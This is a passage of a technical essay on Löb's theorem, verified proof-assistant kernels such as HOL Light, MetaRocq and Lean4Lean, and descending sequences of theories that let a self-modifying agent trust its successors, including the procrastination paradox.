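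The mathematician Nik Weaver has complained about accounts of reasoning that leave a reasoner in this position, accepting every instance of a principle but not the generalisation. The complaint is fair when it is about people. Somebody who understands why L proves each Con(Lₙ) has seen one argument that covers every n, and it would be strange for them to accept its conclusion for each n while doubting that it holds for all n.

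But accepting the generalisation changes the theory. Adding ∀n Con(Lₙ) to L as an axiom gives a theory that proves L consistent but does not prove its own consistency. A set theorist can get the same effect by assuming infinitely many inaccessibles in a single axiom. In either case the stronger theory can be the base of a new series, whose limit again proves every instance of a generalisation but not the generalisation itself, so Weaver's complaint applies again. No fixed theory that meets Löb's conditions can answer it, because the generalisation always implies that the theory itself is consistent.

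Without the generalisation, an agent that can prove Con(L₁₀) and Con(L₁₀₀₀₀) on request still cannot approve a successor that uses L, because it does not know in advance how many universes the successor's proofs will use. It can limit the successor to a thousand universes, but the successor then uses L₁₀₀₀ instead of L. A person supervising the agent might accept the generalisation and add it as an axiom, but the agent cannot do this itself if it may act only on what L proves.

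## Verifying a proof assistant from a higher universe or a stronger theory

Several groups have given this kind of approval to real proof assistants, or to large parts of them. The inner theory is the one whose proofs the assistant checks. The outer theory is the one in which somebody proves the assistant correct. "Correct" covers four separate claims:

1. The inner theory is consistent.
2. The inner theory has a model, in which its axioms are true and its rules lead from true statements only to true statements.
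3. The checker's source code accepts a proof only if the rules of the inner theory allow every step.
4. The machine code does what the source code prescribes.

A theory that has a model is consistent, because ⊥ is not true in any model. Gödel's second theorem applies to both claims, so the outer theory has to go beyond the inner one in some respect. Claims 3 and 4 are only about what programs do with strings of symbols. The statement "If the checker accepts this file, the rules allow every step in it" can be true even if the rules are contradictory, so proving it does not show that the rules are consistent. For these two claims, the outer theory can be weaker than the inner one.

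Part of claim 2 also needs no extra strength. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues separate the soundness of the rules from the existence of a model. A rule is sound if its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold. Soundness in this sense does not imply that any model exists, and a theory can prove it about its own rules. They compare such a proof to the textbook proof, inside set theory, that the rules of first-order logic are sound, which nobody objects to. The extra strength is needed to show that a model exists.

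### Higher-order logic in higher-order logic

Higher-order logic (HOL) is much simpler than the theories of Lean and Rocq. It has a type bool of truth values, a type ind of "individuals", and, for any types σ and τ, a type σ → τ of functions from σ to τ. No type has types as elements, so there are no universes. Type variables let one theorem cover every type.

HOL Light is a proof assistant for this logic. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. One axiom makes functions with the same values equal, one provides a choice operator, and the axiom of infinity makes ind infinite. In 2006 John Harrison set out to verify this kernel in HOL Light itself. HOL cannot prove HOL consistent, so in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison proved two theorems that come close:

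- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an additional axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.

Without the axiom of infinity, ind can have a single element. Then bool has two elements, bool → bool has four, and (bool → bool) → bool has sixteen. Every type built this way is finite, so any infinite set has room for a model of the whole system. The outer theory keeps the axiom of infinity, so it has an infinite set.

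With the axiom of infinity in the inner theory, ind has to be infinite, and the natural numbers will do. The type ind → bool is then as large as the power set of the natural numbers, (ind → bool) → bool is as large as the power set of that, and so on. A model needs a collection larger than every set in this sequence, and HOL cannot prove that there is one. Axiom I says that there is a cardinal ι with

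ℵ₀ < ι, and 2^κ < ι for every κ < ι.

Here ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers, and 2^κ is the size of the power set of a set with κ elements. I includes the first two of the three conditions for a strongly inaccessible cardinal but omits the condition on unions, so it is far weaker than assuming that an inaccessible exists. Ordinary set theory already proves I, because the set V_{ω+ω} has a suitable size.

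Harrison could use almost the same proof for both theorems. The proof needs a collection that is larger than the power set of any smaller set. The natural numbers have this property too, since the power set of a finite set is finite. So he changed only the starting assumption and, at the end, the treatment of the axiom of infinity.

Harrison also wanted the proof to bear on the OCaml code, so he wrote functions in HOL that closely follow the kernel's, including those that rename variables. Renaming is needed when replacing one type with another would make two different variables identical. In λx:bool. x:α, the x in the body has type α, so it is a different variable from the x at the front, and the function ignores its argument. Simply replacing α with bool would give λx:bool. x:bool, which returns its argument. The kernel has to detect this clash and rename one of the variables, and Harrison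 proved that its method for doing so is correct.

According to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming. Such a bug leads to a contradiction whether or not ind is infinite, so even the weaker theorem, about HOL without infinity, would catch it.

His model still left out the rules for defining new constants and types. It also replaced OCaml's exceptions with ordinary return values and ignored an optimisation that compares memory addresses. OCaml also let programs change strings after creating them, so the kernel's data was not fully protected.

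One objection is that a bug in HOL Light might have let the consistency proof go through. Harrison answered that a bug unnoticed elsewhere was unlikely to turn up in just this proof. He added that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a program for a similar logic with a very different internal design. The second answer is better because anyone can run Isabelle/HOL.

### Definitions, and set theory as a hypothesis

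A bad rule for definitions can make a logic inconsistent. Suppose a user defines a constant c of type bool as "all elements of α are equal", where α is a type variable. The logic allows us to replace α with any type. If we choose a type with one element, we can prove that c is true, and if we choose bool, we can prove that c is false. This contradiction arises because α occurs in the definition but not in the type of c. Early versions of the HOL system accepted definitions of this kind.

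Kumar and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to cover definitions. They treated a theory as a list of updates and proved, for each kind of definition, that any model of the theory before the update extends to a model of the theory after it. For a new constant, they used the value of its defining term, after checking that every type variable in the term also occurs in the term's type. A new type in HOL is a copy of part of an existing type, and its model is the corresponding subset. The user must first prove that the subset is not empty, because every HOL type has at least one element. No such theorem can hold for updates that add arbitrary axioms, so they verified HOL Light's three axioms individually.

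They also changed the way in which the extra strength enters. Harrison added an axiom to the outer logic. Kumar and colleagues left the logic alone and put the assumption into the statement of the theorem. They take an arbitrary type U and an arbitrary relation mem on it, to be read as "is a member of", and consider two hypotheses:

- **Set theory.** The relation mem satisfies the axioms of extensionality, separation, power set, union and pairing.
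- **Infinity.** Some element of U has infinitely many members.

The set-theory hypothesis implies that HOL without infinity is consistent and stays consistent after any sequence of definitions. Both hypotheses together imply the same for full HOL. They amount to the axioms of Zermelo's original set theory, which lacks replacement. The axiom of choice follows from the choice operator of the outer logic. ZFC proves that V_{ω+ω} with ordinary membership satisfies both hypotheses, so someone who accepts ZFC needs no new assumptions.

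HOL can satisfy the set-theory hypothesis by itself. Let U be the natural numbers, and let m be a member of n if the binary digit for 2^m in n is 1. For example, 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, so its members are 3, 1 and 0. The number 0 has no members, so it represents the empty set. But each number has only finitely many members, so the infinity hypothesis is false for this relation. In an earlier paper, *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues explain that HOL cannot prove that any relation satisfies both hypotheses, because it could then prove its own consistency.

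Any theorem that assumes a false hypothesis holds trivially. To avoid this, they let U be an unspecified part of a larger type that contains the natural numbers and an arbitrary type α, instead of fixing U as the natural numbers. HOL still proves the set-theory hypothesis for this U. Because nothing is known about the size of α, HOL can no longer refute the infinity hypothesis, so a theorem that assumes it no longer holds trivially.

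For claim 3, they wrote the kernel as a set of functions in HOL and proved that each function returns only theorems that the rules allow. A tool then translated these functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition in HOL, and produced a proof for each function that the translation behaves like the original. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues later completed claim 4 with *Candle* (2022), a verified version of HOL Light whose correctness theorem extends to the machine code. Myreen and Davis had already done the same for Milawa, a prover with a weaker logic, and their proof needed no assumption beyond HOL.

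Kumar and colleagues did their proofs in HOL4, a proof assistant that nobody has verified and that is at least as complicated as the kernel they verified with it. They accept that something must be trusted, but say it need not be HOL4, because other programs can recheck the exported proofs. They would also like the verified kernel to check the proof of its own correctness. That would be good but not conclusive evidence, since a broken checker might accept a wrong proof about itself. Their work also uncovered mistakes in an earlier formal description of HOL's semantics, written for the ProofPower system.

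### Models of Coq in Coq

Rocq was called Coq until recently, and most work on verifying it uses the old name. The inner theory now has universes, and the assumption needed to verify it depends on how many it has.

In *Coq in Coq* (1997), Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner proved in Coq that computation in the Calculus of Constructions always ends, and obtained a working type checker from the proof. The Calculus of Constructions is the core of Rocq's type theory, without inductive types or a hierarchy of universes above Prop.

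Barras's later *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets* builds set-theoretic models, as Werner had done on paper. Hereditarily finite sets are enough for the pure Calculus of Constructions because, as in HOL without infinity, nothing in the theory forces a type to be infinite. Barras assumed Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with inaccessible cardinals for the extension with infinitely many universes, and the cardinals interpret the universes as in Werner's model. He stated the axioms of these set theories in Coq and tried to replace as many of them as possible with constructions from Coq's own universes.

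His models do not cover everything that Rocq accepts. Kumar and colleagues describe the inner theory as a reduced version of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions. The published models include the natural numbers, but not the full range of inductive types. They also concern only claims 1 and 2, so they do not show whether Rocq's kernel follows the rules.

### Why a type checker's termination can require extra strength

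A proof of claim 3 for HOL does not have to address consistency. In dependent type theory, claim 3 and consistency are harder to separate because types can contain terms. For example, a list of length 2 + 2 should have the same type as a list of length 4, and the kernel checks this by computing. If the computation could run forever, the kernel might never return an answer.

Normalisation is the statement that computation ends for every well-typed term. For a type theory like Rocq's, without added axioms, it implies consistency:

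1. Suppose that the false proposition had a proof t that depends on no assumptions.
2. By normalisation, t computes in finitely many steps to a term that allows no further computation. Computing does not change the type of a term, so the result is also a proof of the false proposition.
3. When a term belongs to a data type, depends on no assumptions and allows no further computation, it begins with one of the constructors of that type. The constructors are the basic ways of making an element, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers.
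4. The false proposition is a data type with no constructors, so it has no such term.

Rocq can prove the auxiliary facts in lines 2 and 3 about its own theory. If it could also prove normalisation for the whole theory, it would prove itself consistent.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to write and verify a type checker for Rocq in Rocq. It takes normalisation as an axiom. The inner and outer theories both have Rocq's infinite hierarchy of universes. The additional strength comes from the axiom, which is about the inner theory, whereas Barras's assumption was about sets. Anyone who doubts that Rocq's theory is consistent has just as much reason to doubt the axiom. MetaRocq therefore provides evidence for claim 3 but none for claim 1.

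Sozeau, Forster and colleagues defend this division of labour in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025). Coq's theory had long been stable, while its kernel had averaged about one critical bug a year, so they would rather ask people to trust the theory than the code. They also prove that their checker is complete, meaning it accepts every well-typed term.

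MetaRocq's second assumption concerns Rocq's guard checker, the component that must make sure that recursive functions terminate. In 2024, Carneiro noted that MetaCoq assumed the guard checker's properties as axioms, although this component had been a source of soundness bugs. He added that the verified checker could not yet handle Rocq's standard library. It lacked a rule that identifies a function f with λx. f x, and an older form of universe polymorphism. The version that Sozeau, Forster and colleagues published in 2025 still lacks both features and Rocq's module system, and it still assumes normalisation.

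*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2024), by Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues, avoids such axioms by choosing a smaller inner theory. It has function types, pairs, natural numbers, identity types and a single universe. The outer theory is a part of Coq's theory that has inductive types and a few universes but not the impredicative Prop. In this outer theory, they prove that an algorithm can decide whether a term has a given type, and they obtain a verified checker that people can run.

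The main difference between the two theories is the number of universes, so this is a real example of a prover with several universes verifying one with fewer. The proof does not extend to Rocq's whole hierarchy, since the outer theory would then be verifying itself. It also does not cover the general inductive types that make Rocq practical.

### Lean4Lean

Lean4Lean is Mario Carneiro's type checker for Lean, written in Lean. In his 2024 measurements, it checked all of Mathlib in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the standard kernel, which is written in C++. Lean4Lean follows the C++ code closely, and most of the oddities he found in one were also in the other. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore indirect evidence about the kernel that most people use.

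A verification of Lean cannot assume normalisation as an axiom, as MetaRocq does, because normalisation is false for Lean. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a well-typed term whose computation never ends. The term relies on combining an impredicative Prop with the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Carneiro showed that the problem can also make the kernel run forever when it compares ordinary terms.

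He solves this by limiting the checker to 1,000 nested recursive calls, which is enough for Mathlib. If the checker uses them up, it stops with an error. He aims to prove that every term the checker accepts is well typed. This would not guarantee that the checker accepts every well-typed term, and Lean's kernel is known to reject some. Because he does not need to prove that Lean's computations end, the outer theory can be Lean itself, with the same universes and no extra axiom.

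Consistency is a separate part of the project, which Carneiro wants to prove relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for each finite n, as in his 2019 thesis. In a summary for the TYPES 2025 conference, he notes that the kernel implements a theory without Lean's three standard axioms, whereas the thesis covers the theory with them. This difference doesn't matter for consistency, because removing axioms cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent.

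The verification attempt has already uncovered a mistake in the thesis's proof of unique typing, which states that if a term has two types, the rules of the theory make those types equal. The proof sorted derivations into numbered layers. It assumed that substituting a term from layer j into a term from layer i gives a result in layer max(i, j), but the result may be as high as layer i + j. Carneiro therefore listed unique typing as a conjecture in 2024. The consistency proof still holds because it can avoid unique typing, but the correctness of the checker depends on some form of the conjecture.

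In the version of the paper published in 2026, Carneiro reports correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. The largest theoretical gap concerns inductive types. Lean4Lean can check them, but he has not yet worked out exactly which equations a valid inductive definition adds to the theory. His 2026 talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, on the POPL conference programme, covers the verification of large parts of the type checker and open problems in the theory.

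Claim 3 deserves this effort because Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs. Work on Lean4Lean led to the discovery and repair of one. In July 2026 the developers fixed another, which Ramana Kumar had found. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, which Carneiro's formal theory does not yet describe.

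A second checker offers only partial protection. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did not have the July bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference describes another false proof that both the standard kernel and nanoda accepted because of an error in the test for whether a type is a proposition. The developers believe that Lean4Lean does not share this error.

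All these bugs were in the code. Nobody has derived a contradiction from ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles, and adding more inaccessibles to the outer theory would not have revealed any of the bugs.

### Numbered reflection in Nuprl

Nuprl, a proof assistant from Cornell University, included a reflection rule for inferring G from "G is provable". Allen, Constable, Howe and Aitken described it in *The Semantics of Reflected Proof* (1990). If someone has shown that a proof-constructing program always succeeds on a certain kind of problem, the rule lets them use the result without running the program to produce the full proof.

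Löb's theorem makes an unrestricted reflection rule dangerous, so each use of the rule has a number. The formula □ᵢG means that G has a proof in which every use of reflection has a number below i. A use numbered i permits only the step from □ᵢG to G.

How much this rule adds depends on whether it may be applied under a hypothesis. If □ᵢG must first be proved without hypotheses, the rule gives a sound theory no new theorems. A proof of G already exists, and a patient user could find it and write it out, so the rule only makes it faster to establish G.

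The rule is stronger if it can be applied under a hypothesis. We can then assume □ᵢG, apply the rule to obtain G, and discharge the assumption to conclude □ᵢG → G. This is local reflection. The proof of Löb's theorem shows what the numbers are for. The only step in that proof that needs reflection now has the number i. That step gives □ᵢB → A, and hence B, the self-referential sentence equivalent to □ᵢB → A.

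Completing the argument requires □ᵢB. But the proof of B used reflection with the number i, so it establishes only □ᵢ₊₁B, and A remains unproved.

The numbers thus have the same function as universe levels and the stages of the hierarchy T, T+1, T+2 and so on. A user can always choose a larger number, but no single use of the rule covers proofs with every number, including its own.

Anand and Rahli formalised Nuprl's type theory, including a hierarchy of universes, in Coq and proved that its rules are sound. This reduces the consistency of Nuprl to that of Coq. Kumar and colleagues point out that the work did not yet include a verified implementation.

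### The cost of repeating a verification

Each of these projects ends with an outer theory that has not been verified. Harrison's theorem rests on HOL with axiom I. Proving that theory consistent in the same way requires a second cardinal above ι with the same closure property, to make room for a type of size ι, its power set, the power set of that, and so on. The next round requires a third such cardinal. In set theory, the first round uses V_{ω+ω}, the second uses V_{ω+ω+ω}, and each further round moves up by another ω.

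ZFC proves that all these stages exist, so anyone who accepts ZFC can justify any finite number of rounds. For MetaRocq, another round would mean verifying a checker for Rocq extended with the normalisation axiom. The existing axiom does not cover this larger theory, so the project would have to assume something new about it.

This is less serious for users of proof assistants than it sounds. A mathematician who already accepts ZFC needs only one proof that HOL Light's theorems are true, carried out in a theory that ZFC justifies. Any remaining doubt about the logic is a doubt about ZFC, which the mathematician faced before using a computer. Carneiro's proposal to verify Lean relative to a well-studied theory, such as ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, has the same purpose, and it would succeed even if nobody ever verified that theory.

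New versions of the software don't require successively stronger theories either. If the developers of HOL Light rewrite the kernel but keep the logic, they have to prove claims 3 and 4 again, but these require no stronger theory. They can reuse the proof that HOL has a model however many times they rewrite the kernel.

This works because the person who judges the new kernel keeps that job and the outer theory, and leaves only proof checking to the kernel. An agent that builds its own successor has to hand over both jobs. If an agent that works in ZFC builds a successor that works in HOL, the successor can still verify that a new program follows the rules of HOL, but not that HOL is consistent.

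## Descending sequences of theories with no lowest member

Every chain of approvals in these hierarchies ends, because each handover moves to a smaller ordinal or to fewer universes. But a sequence of theories can also descend forever, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on for every n. An agent that starts at T₀ then never runs out of successors, even if each theory is weaker than the one before. A larger index here means a theory further down, unlike in T+1, T+2 and T+3.

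Logicians knew of such sequences long before anyone proposed them for agents. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasted them with the ascending progressions that Feferman studied. An ascending progression grows as someone keeps reflecting on what they already accept, while descending ones "rest on presumption", since the claim to knowledge comes at the start, in T₀. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up the idea for self-modifying agents in their 2013 paper, but the most obvious version of it fails.

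### The naive sequence

Let Tₙ consist of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, that is, all sentences

∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

This is a proper definition, although it looks circular because the axioms of each theory mention the next theory. One program can list the axioms of Tₙ for any n. It only has to write down a formula describing its own behaviour on input n+1, and the diagonal lemma supplies that formula.

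The theories are too similar to be consistent. If a proof in T₀ uses no special fact about the number 0, adding one to every index in it gives a proof in T₁. Since T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, it can also prove that its own proofs of this kind are sound, which leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

To make this exact, let K be a theory with an extra letter k for an unspecified number. Its axioms are those of PA and ∀x (□ₖ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)) for every φ that does not contain k. If we put 0 for k, any K-proof becomes a T₀-proof, and if we put 1 for k, it becomes a T₁-proof. (Proof assistants reuse a universe-polymorphic proof at a higher level in much the same way.) Now let A be any sentence without k, and reason in K:

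1. Suppose that K proves A.
2. Putting k+1 for k in that proof gives a proof of A in Tₖ₊₁. So □ₖ₊₁A.
3. K has the axiom □ₖ₊₁A → A. So A.

K therefore proves "if K proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, K proves A for every A, including ⊥. Substituting 0, 1, 2 and so on for k in the proof of ⊥ shows that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's condition

Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The new Tₙ consists of PA and all sentences

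ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

Suppose ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can verify each case by decoding n and checking the result. So T₀ proves ψ(0), T₁ proves ψ(1), and so on. Each theory can then drop its condition and prove the full soundness schema for the next one, as in the naive sequence.

The index shift no longer leads to a contradiction. If we give K the conditional axioms, steps 1 and 2 of the argument still work, but step 3 yields only ψ(k) → A. To get A, K would have to prove ψ(k) for an unspecified k, which amounts to proving that ZF is consistent. T₀ can drop its condition because it proves ψ(0) by calculation, and T₁ can do the same with ψ(1), but neither calculation proves ψ(n) for all n.

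This only shows that one route to a contradiction is closed. The proof that there is no other goes through ZF:

1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.
2. PA can verify that ψ(N) is false. Every extra axiom of T_N begins "if ψ(N)", so PA already proves them all, and T_N has the same theorems as PA.
3. ψ(N−1) is true, so the theory just above T_N is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. The one above that is PA+2. Continuing up to the top, T₀ is PA+N.
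4. ZF proves that every PA+m is sound. So T₀ is consistent.

ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify the proof of ⊥ and conclude that ZF is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is T₀. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could verify the proof of ⊥, and since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ would be inconsistent too.

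If we replace ψ(n) with a condition that fails at a known point, such as n < 3, then T₀ is PA+3, T₁ is PA+2, T₂ is PA+1, and every theory from T₃ on is PA. An agent at T₀ can make at most three trusted handovers. T₀, T₁ and T₂ prove Goodstein's theorem, but T₃ does not. If ZF were inconsistent, Herreshoff's sequence would be the same kind of finite tower, and its height would be the code of the first contradiction.

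### Why these theories are unsound

Each of Herreshoff's theories proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses the index shift again. Reason in K, with the conditional axioms:

1. Suppose that K proves "ZF is inconsistent".
2. Putting k+1 for k in that proof shows that Tₖ₊₁ proves it too.
3. If ψ(k) is true, K trusts Tₖ₊₁, so ZF is inconsistent.
4. If ψ(k) is false, k codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so again ZF is inconsistent.

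K therefore proves "if K proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, K proves that ZF is inconsistent. Replacing k with n in that proof gives a proof in Tₙ, so if ZF is consistent, every theory in the sequence has a false theorem.

T₀ also proves, for each ordinary number, that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. So in any model of T₀, the number that codes such a proof must be nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number. Inside such a model, the sequence looks like the toy case with a nonstandard N in place of 3. T₀ is PA+N, and each handover subtracts one. The countdown would end after N handovers, but no agent gets there in an ordinary number of steps.

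How much this matters depends on the kind of claim being proved. The theories are consistent and contain PA, so all their Π1 theorems are true. None of them will therefore prove that a machine never does damage if it eventually will. But like PA + ¬Con(PA), they are unreliable about claims that something will happen. An agent whose task is to make an alarm ring some day could wire the alarm to a search for a contradiction in ZF, expecting the search to find one.

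In exchange, the successors stay strong. T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, which contains PA, so T₀ contains PA+1. By the same reasoning T₁ contains PA+1, so T₀ contains PA+2. Repeating the argument shows that every theory in the sequence contains PA+m for every m, and all of them prove Goodstein's theorem. Each theory is still weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not.

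### A sound sequence for goals of avoidance

MIRI held a workshop in December 2013, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists two short notes from it that bear on this problem. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano on a version without false theorems. They replaced the soundness schema with a consistency statement, so that Tₙ is PA plus one axiom,

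ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

Here ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF. If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves ψ(n) and therefore Con(Tₙ₊₁). The theories are consistent by the same argument as before, except that the finite tower now consists of PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on. This time their consistency implies their soundness, because the only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁), which is true since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

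The derivation of "ZFC is inconsistent" now fails at step 3. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can also prove that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, by the earlier argument about counterexamples. But "ZFC is inconsistent" is not a Π1 sentence, because it states that a certain proof exists.

Fallenstein also gives a version that does not mention set theory. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of ⊥ in T₀ itself. PA then proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, it is equivalent to some finite stage of the series PA, PA + Con(PA), and so on, so that stage is also inconsistent. Anyone who believes every stage is consistent can therefore accept the whole descending sequence.

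Agents can use these theories if their goal G is a Π1 sentence. An agent at Tₙ then needs to trust Tₙ₊₁ only about sentences of the form b → G, where b describes the successor's action. If a finite calculation settles whether b happens, b → G is also a Π1 sentence, so the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ is enough to justify that trust. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". This is a Π1 sentence if a bounded calculation can settle whether the world still exists at time t, for instance because the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t.

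The goals "cure this disease some day" and "answer every request eventually" are not Π1, but adding a deadline makes them Π1. For example, "answer every request within a week" is Π1 because a single late answer would refute it. However, the agent's designer has to choose the deadline, and a bad choice may make the goal impossible or too easy.

Fallenstein argues that the successors eventually stop losing strength, as measured by the proof-theoretic ordinal. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 sentence, so Tₙ proves it and hence everything else that Tₙ₊₁ proves. The ordinals can therefore only fall or stay the same as n grows. They cannot fall infinitely often, so the ordinal is constant from some n₀ onwards. An agent that starts at T with index n₀ can hand over as often as it likes without losing more strength on this measure.

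Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal ε₀, the same as PA. This is correct if the ordinal is defined in terms of provable well-orderings (with ACA₀ in place of PA, so that well-orderings can be expressed), because each theory adds only a true arithmetical sentence, which cannot raise the ordinal. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, calls this ordinal a "somewhat coarse notion of strength" for a similar reason. The constant ordinal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since it would be ε₀ even if every successor fell back to plain PA.

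The successors keep more than PA, since each Tₙ proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and every further finite repetition. But none of them proves Goodstein's theorem. Suppose that PA plus a true Π1 sentence π proves that some program stops on every input. Modify the program so that it also searches for a counterexample to π and stops when either task finishes. PA alone proves that the modified program stops on every input, and because π is true, the search never succeeds and both programs compute the same function. True consistency statements therefore add nothing to the functions that PA can prove to be defined everywhere, and the length of a Goodstein sequence grows faster than all of those. An agent that starts at T₀ could not have approved the Goodstein machine anyway, so handing over loses nothing in this case.

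In an online discussion of the workshop notes, a reader objected that any computable sequence of this sort collapses into a single theory and so cannot be useful, since an agent would have no reason to use T₁ instead of T₀. The sequence does collapse, because T₀ already proves everything that the later theories prove. Fallenstein replied that T₀ + Con(T₀) is stronger than T₀ just as T₀ is stronger than T₁, so the objection would also rule out T₀ and every other sound theory, including PA. An agent also has a positive reason to use T₁, because an agent at T₀ can approve a successor at T₁ but not one at T₀. I would add, in the objector's favor, that this reason depends on the agent needing a successor.

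### The procrastination paradox

Could a cleverer condition than ψ give a sequence that is sound and also has full trust? A story about a button shows that it could not. Suppose that agents 0, 1, 2 and so on act one after another, and that their shared goal is for somebody to press a button. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ, and each theory trusts the next. An agent leaves the button alone if its theory proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. For simplicity, let the agents be able to tell whether a proof exists. Now reason in Tₙ:

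1. Agent n+1 presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will.
2. In the second case a later agent does press it, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁.
3. Either way, some agent after n presses the button.

For every n, Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, so agent n does not press it. As a result, no agent ever presses the button, although T₀ proves that one will.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, states the general result, which he credits to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so none is true of the ordinary natural numbers. The argument works only if a formula of arithmetic describes the whole sequence, but any sequence that an agent can compute has such a formula.

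Agents with a reasonable time limit on proof search would fail in the same way, waiting forever. In Herreshoff's sequence, checking ψ(n) is quick and the rest of the argument is the same for every n, so these agents would still find the proof.

A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* pointed out that two other approaches to self-trust have the same problem. One is Christiano's probabilistic logic, which assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The other is reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously because so many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems and because infinite situations seem so unlikely.

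That reply works for goals with a deadline. If some agent must press the button by noon, the last agent before noon can't leave it to a successor, so it presses the button. But the paradox does not require the agents to complete an infinite task. They go wrong on the first day by putting off something they could have done at once, because the theory contains no date by which they must stop waiting.

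### How much trust an infinite sequence can contain

Between consistency and the full soundness schema there are intermediate kinds of trust, which depend on the form of the statement. Each kind below begins with the quantifiers shown, followed by something that a finite calculation can settle:

- **Σ₁**: there is an x. Example: "the program halts."
- **Π₂**: for every x there is a y. Example: "every request gets an answer."
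- **Σ₂**: there is an x such that for every y. Example: "from some day on, the system never fails."
- **Π₃**: for every x there is a y such that for every z.

A theory is Π₂-sound if all its Π₂ theorems are true, and soundness for other classes of sentences is defined the same way. Π₂-soundness is equivalent to Σ₁-soundness, because a theory that proves a Π₂ sentence "for every x there is a y" also proves each instance, which is a Σ₁ sentence. Likewise, Π₃-soundness is equivalent to Σ₂-soundness.

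Pakhomov and Walsh determine which kinds of trust an infinite sequence can have. Their results for arithmetic concern extensions of elementary arithmetic (EA), which has exponentiation but only a little induction. A set is listable, or "recursively enumerable", if a program can list its members, and each theory in the table has a listable set of axioms.

| Each theory proves the next one… | Conditions on the sequence | Is there one? |
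|---|---|---|
| consistent | computable; all theories are consistent extensions of EA | yes |
| consistent | listable; all theories extend EA; T₀ is consistent; EA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)" | no |
| Π₂-sound | computable; all theories are Π₂-sound extensions of EA | yes |
| Π₃-sound | listable; all theories extend EA; T₀ is Π₃-sound | no |
| Π¹₁-sound | any sequence, computable or not; all theories are Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ | no |

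The results in the first two rows are older. Haim Gaifman asked whether a sequence as in the first row exists, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it does, but that no such sequence meets the extra condition in the second row. The proof of the second result is short if EA can verify that each Tₙ extends it. Let E be the statement that some Tₙ is consistent, and work in EA + E. Pick a consistent Tₙ. It contains EA and proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it also proves E. Hence EA + E is consistent. This argument shows that EA + E proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Therefore E is false, and T₀ is inconsistent after all.

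The naive sequence also fails for this reason. Both repaired sequences avoid this failure because their base theory can verify ψ(n) for each n but cannot prove ∀n ψ(n), so it cannot prove that the trust continues through the whole sequence. Fallenstein notes this about the consistency sequence in a footnote. An agent in such a sequence can approve its next successor, but it cannot prove in PA that every later agent can do the same.

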